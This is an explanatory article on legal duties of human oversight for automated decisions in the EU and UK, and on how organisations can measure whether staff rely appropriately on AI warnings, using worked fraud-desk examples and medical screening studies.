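Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision can still be based "solely" on automated processing even if an employee approves every result. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The employee who must hang up on every flagged caller wouldn't meet that test.

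The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a harder case in December 2023 (C-634/21), in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

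The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the woman couldn't have got an explanation of the score from SCHUFA under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

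The court therefore considered how a score is used after it leaves the company that produced it. A vendor that calls its fraud score "advisory" may still be making decisions if its customers close the account of almost everyone who scores above 0.8. The court didn't say how often customers must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it, and that rate alone wouldn't be enough to tell. A bank may agree with an excellent detector 95% of the time whether it checks every flag thoroughly or checks none.

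Article 22 fits the Baltimore case less well. It protects people from decisions made without meaningful human involvement. At Kenwood, at least half a dozen people handled the alert or the report that followed it, but the police didn't rely on the ones who knew the answer.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

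These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so many fraud desks may fall outside Article 14.

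Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, as the poor results of general disclaimers suggest. The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this in policing, migration and border control. The rule would cover a shop's watchlist like Rite Aid's.

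Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 80% of correct matches and 10% of wrong ones. If they judge independently, both will accept only 1% of the wrong matches, but also only 64% of the correct ones. The protection against wrong matches is weaker if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and tends to agree. A second review also doesn't control what happens afterwards. The police responded to the Kenwood alert even though three people had reviewed it and reached the right conclusion.

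### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

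The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long said in its guidance that a reviewer's involvement must be active and not just a token gesture. The reviewer should weigh the recommendation against other information and have the authority to reject it.

Failing that test now has milder consequences. Under the old rules, an organisation needed one of a few exceptions before it could make a significant decision automatically. Now it generally needs only a lawful basis and safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A UK bank therefore has less reason than before to pretend that a person made the decision, but customers will more often have to object after the decision is made.

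### Does a duty of oversight protect people or shift blame?

Supporters of oversight duties can point to Baltimore County's records. If the software had sent police automatically, at least 99 of every 100 responses would have been unnecessary. Staff stopped nearly all of those alerts, and on the evening in question this took them about two minutes.

Having a person involved in an automated decision may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several roles for people in such decisions, including preserving the dignity of those affected and making someone answerable to them. For example, someone wrongly accused of theft can argue with a shop manager but not with an alert. But the conversation is only a formality unless the manager is free to change the outcome.

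Ben Green argues the opposite in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the rules give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software. They also let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to front-line staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

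The early reactions in Baltimore County fit her description. Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed" and that its involvement ended once the alert was resolved. The superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, and the district promised reminders and retraining for staff. But the inspector general couldn't confirm that administrators had received the training the district described, because no attendance records were available. The principal made a serious mistake, but other people had chosen to send her the alert and to deliver its cancellation as a separate text message.

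She doesn't have to be the only one blamed. The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials, and in the Rite Aid case the FTC acted against the company, not its shop employees. Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, said the case was about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment", as quoted by Kelleher in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*. That criticism applies to a police officer who had the photograph and time to look at it, but it is less fair to a shop assistant whose phone shows a match and an order to approach the customer.

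Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed, before putting it into use. Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, but it doesn't make most organisations test whether oversight works. A bank that punished employees only for ignoring flags would struggle to argue that it had given them authority or support.

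## How can an organisation tell whether its warnings help?

A detector can be accurate and still make no difference, as the cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen showed. A warning is useful only to the extent that it changes people's decisions. An organisation therefore has to compare the decisions its staff make when they have the warnings with those they would have made without them, which a vendor's accuracy figure does not measure.

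### How much of the detector's advantage survives?

In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and further readers settle disputed cases in a step called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's opinion with that of Google's AI system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it. The researchers knew from 39 months of follow-up which women were later found to have cancer.

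In 136 of the women, the cancer was found between screening rounds. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of these cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers, so the AI seemed able to double the number found early. But the arbitrators dismissed most of the extra finds, which left the figures at 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% without it. Across all cancers, sensitivity was about the same with the AI (49.2%) as without it (48.0%). The AI was still useful because it cut estimated reading time by about 40%, even though it led to 53% more arbitrations.

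The arbitrators sometimes had reason to doubt the AI. They dismissed 93 cancers that it had flagged, and the researchers knew the exact location of 84 of them. In 36 of these, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place.

Many evaluations combine old human decisions with new AI ones instead of having arbitrators review the new disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* did this with 275,900 mammograms. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, the simulation used the original arbitration decision or, if there had been none, the second reader's opinion. If the AI flagged a cancer that both readers had missed, there was no arbitration decision to use, so the simulation followed the second reader and the woman wasn't recalled. For the same reason, the AI couldn't cause a needless recall of a healthy woman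 whom both readers had cleared.

A simulation that assumed arbitrators accept every flag would err in the opposite direction. On the London data, it would have credited the AI arrangement with 32.4% of the cancers between rounds instead of 8.8%. Old records also can't show how people would have reacted to a message they never saw, such as a notice that the system has abstained.

### Two hundred decisions

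Suppose two teams on the fraud desk judge the same 200 test calls, half of them fraudulent. Each employee records an answer, sees the detector's verdict and then gives a final answer. Both teams give the same first answers, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Caller | First answer | Detector | Calls | Team A right at the end | Team B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
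| Fraudulent | Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Fraudulent | Wrong | Right | 35 | 30 | 16 |
| Fraudulent | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Honest | Right | Wrong | 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Honest | Wrong | Right | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 200 | 162 | 162 |

Adding up the rows gives the accuracy of each arrangement, and the earlier formulas give its sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

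| | Accuracy | Frauds caught, of 100 | Honest callers stopped, of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees alone | 70% | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Detector alone | 80% | 90 | 30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Team A with detector | 81% | 87 | 25 | 1.80 | −0.23 |
| Team B with detector | 81% | 76 | 14 | 1.79 | 0.19 |

Both teams did much better than employees alone, so the warnings helped. But they beat the detector by only two calls in 200, which could easily be chance, and their d′ was no higher than the detector's. Someone who always sided with whichever was right when the employee and the detector disagreed would have made 190 correct calls.

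The teams are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Team B misses 11 more of every 100 frauds than Team A and stops 11 fewer of every 100 honest callers. At the earlier costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 10 for a false alarm, Team A's mistakes on the test cost 1,550 and Team B's cost 2,540. But Team B's mistakes would cost less on a phone line where 1 call in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the error rates stayed the same, 100,000 calls would cost about 142,000 with Team B and 251,000 with Team A. The two teams' costs are equal when about 9% of calls are fraudulent, so a manager who relied on a test in which half the calls are fraudulent would copy the wrong team for this phone line.

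Two further measures, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, show how each team responded when it disagreed with the detector:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after right advice. Team A corrected 40 of 50 (80%) and Team B 25 of 50 (50%).
- Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people keep against wrong advice. Team A kept 12 of 30 (40%) and Team B 27 of 30 (90%).

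Ideally both would be 100%. The measures leave out calls where the person's first answer matched the advice because, as von Felten and colleagues explain, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or simply thought the same. So they also don't capture the harm done when wrong advice confirms a mistake, as it did for the trivia teams.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants shown example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those shown feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than those shown no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, and the study couldn't establish whether examples did more good than harm overall. Like the two invented teams, one strong trivia team studied by Gor and colleagues rejected too much good advice,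 and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Skill at answering questions didn't predict skill at using the AI.

A manager also needs to know what to fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Its benchmark is a rational decision-maker facing the same task, but a rougher version can use the perfect score of 190 instead.

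Team A followed the detector in 58 of the 80 disagreements, although the detector was right in only 50. That guaranteed at least eight mistakes and limited the team's score to 182. It lost another 20 points by misjudging which calls to follow. Team B followed the detector only 28 times, which limited its score to 168, but it lost only six more points through such misjudgements. Team A needs better ways to check flags, and Team B should accept more of them.

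### Three rates of over-reliance for one team

Published studies define these terms differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten measured only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in the end. Another ten also considered people's first answers, as Schemmer's measures do. The other two measured whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

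Correcting an initially wrong answer after receiving correct advice counts as "appropriate reliance" in the first scheme, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third, so the word "over-reliance" can describe a good decision.

The over-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. Team A ended up agreeing with 28 of the detector's 40 wrong verdicts, a rate of 70%. Employees had first been right in 30 of those 40 cases and gave up 18 of their right answers, a rate of 60%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 18 by all 80 disagreements, which gives 22.5%. A bank that compared its own rate with a published one could be misled unless it checked that both used the same formula. It should also check who took part, since 20 of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise.

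A combined score can improve even when one of its components doesn't. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the display, even though participants didn't override more of the wrong advice.

All these measures require a system that gives one verdict, which the person accepts or rejects. They suit a fraud flag, but not a chatbot that an investigator uses to work through a case. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the share of work steps that a tool saves. If a task takes six steps with the tool and would take ten without it, the score is 0.4. In a test with 40 programmers, the average score was 0.45 with a one-hour limit and 0.31 with a four-hour limit. However, the number of steps without the tool is a software estimate, and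 the score does not measure whether the work was right.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of warnings that staff disregard, and managers can read it from the software's records. If only 10% of warnings are correct, staff who make no mistakes will override 90% of them. Managers may therefore be wrong to take a high rate as a sign of careless staff or a useless detector.

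The same 90% could also result from very poor work. Suppose 10 of 100 flags are correct and staff act on 10 of the 100. They may have stopped all 10 frauds, or acted against 10 honest callers and let every fraud through. Choosing at random would stop one fraud on average.

An override rate can still reveal some problems. If staff override a share o of flags and the PPV is q, at least |o − (1 − q)| of their decisions on flags must be wrong. With a PPV of 4.5%, for example, staff who override only 60% of flags must be acting needlessly on at least 35.5% of all flags. A rate equal to 1 − q doesn't show that the decisions were right, because overriding correct flags can offset accepting false ones. Teams A and B overrode 11% and 26% of the detector's verdicts (flags and clearances together) and were equally accurate.

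The London arbitrators' decisions show why an organisation has to sort overrides by outcome. The arbitrators correctly dismissed the AI's flag on 2,307 healthy women and wrongly dismissed it on the 93 women with cancer. About 96% of these overrides were right, but the other 4% included most of the early detections that might have justified using the AI.

The records should also distinguish flags that employees dismissed unread from flags they checked and then dismissed. A flag that prompted a check served its purpose, even if the caller turned out to be honest.

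### Testing three ways of working

A sound test compares staff working with no system, with a system that gives a verdict on every case, and with one that can also return "inconclusive". Randomly assigning cases, employees or shifts to these three conditions makes the groups comparable. If the same employees handle calls in all three, what they learn from the warnings may affect how they handle other calls, as may have happened in Copenhagen. Assigning whole teams avoids this but requires more data.

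The software should score every call in all three conditions and hide the score where employees work alone. Researchers can then compare the same kinds of call with and without a warning. The invented results below show how many frauds employees at the fraud desk with two thresholds stopped per 100,000 calls.

| Detector's score | Frauds | Stopped with no system | Stopped with warnings and a band |
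|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Inconclusive | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| Below the lower threshold | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 63 |

The separate rows show that the flags helped a good deal and the word "inconclusive" did harm, although the total suggests only a small benefit. If employees had handled the inconclusive calls as well as they did without the system, they would have stopped 70 frauds. The manager should rewrite or hide the message and test again before paying for a better detector. The manager also needs the same breakdown for honest callers, because a warning could stop more frauds simply by making employees suspicious of everyone.

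In a test, employees should have the same time per call as in normal work, and frauds should be just as rare. The test needs about 150 frauds in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of frauds caught. If 1 call in 1,000 is fraudulent, the three conditions would need about 450,000 calls in total.

If withholding a warning seems unacceptable, an organisation can have staff decide first and reveal the warning afterwards. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, radiology staff completed their usual process without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed the case while a researcher timed them. An organisation can use this design to measure what the extra review finds and how long it takes, but not how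 the warning would have affected the first readers if they had seen it from the start.

### Silent running before launch

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the classifier processes live cases but staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model designed to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. In development its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.90. In silent running it fell to 0.50, no better than a coin toss. The team found that the live cases differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91, and no patient's care had depended on the faulty version.

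A silent period also shows how many flags staff would receive each day, how many would be correct and where to set the thresholds. An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used the results of its silent period to choose settings and prepare safety documents.

Silent running can also show the most that warnings could help. If employees already stop 54 of the 60 frauds that the detector would flag, obeying every flag could stop only six more. Silent running can't show how many of those six frauds employees would stop if they saw the flags, or how many honest callers they would cut off.

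Hospitals often don't collect enough information to answer even the first set of questions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC and PPV, but far fewer checked the output against what was wrong with the patients. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials.

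### Seeded cases and follow-up after launch

After launch, a manager can plant test cases whose correct answer is known. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A fraud desk could use actors and synthetic voices. Its tests should include false flags, missed frauds and inconclusive results as well as correct warnings, because otherwise employees could pass every test by following the system's output.

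However, seeding changes the base rate. An employee who takes 300 calls a week would normally get a fraudulent call about once every three weeks. Planting one a week would make frauds more than four times as common, and people catch more fakes when fakes are common. Spreading a few seeded calls over many employees would distort the results less. Employees should know that tests take place, and a planted alert must not be able to reach the police or block a real account.

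An organisation still needs to track the outcomes of real calls, because actors may not sound like future fraudsters. Complaints reveal some missed frauds after a few weeks. Random checks of cleared calls would find almost no fraud, since only about 5 in 98,000 are fraudulent. Auditors should therefore concentrate on calls just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

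False alarms are easier to overlook. When an employee hangs up on a flagged caller, no fraud follows, and the record looks the same whether the caller was a criminal or a customer. The desk can find out by ringing a random sample of the customers these callers claimed to be, using their known numbers. Without these calls, it would not know whether its PPV had fallen. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their systems in routine use.
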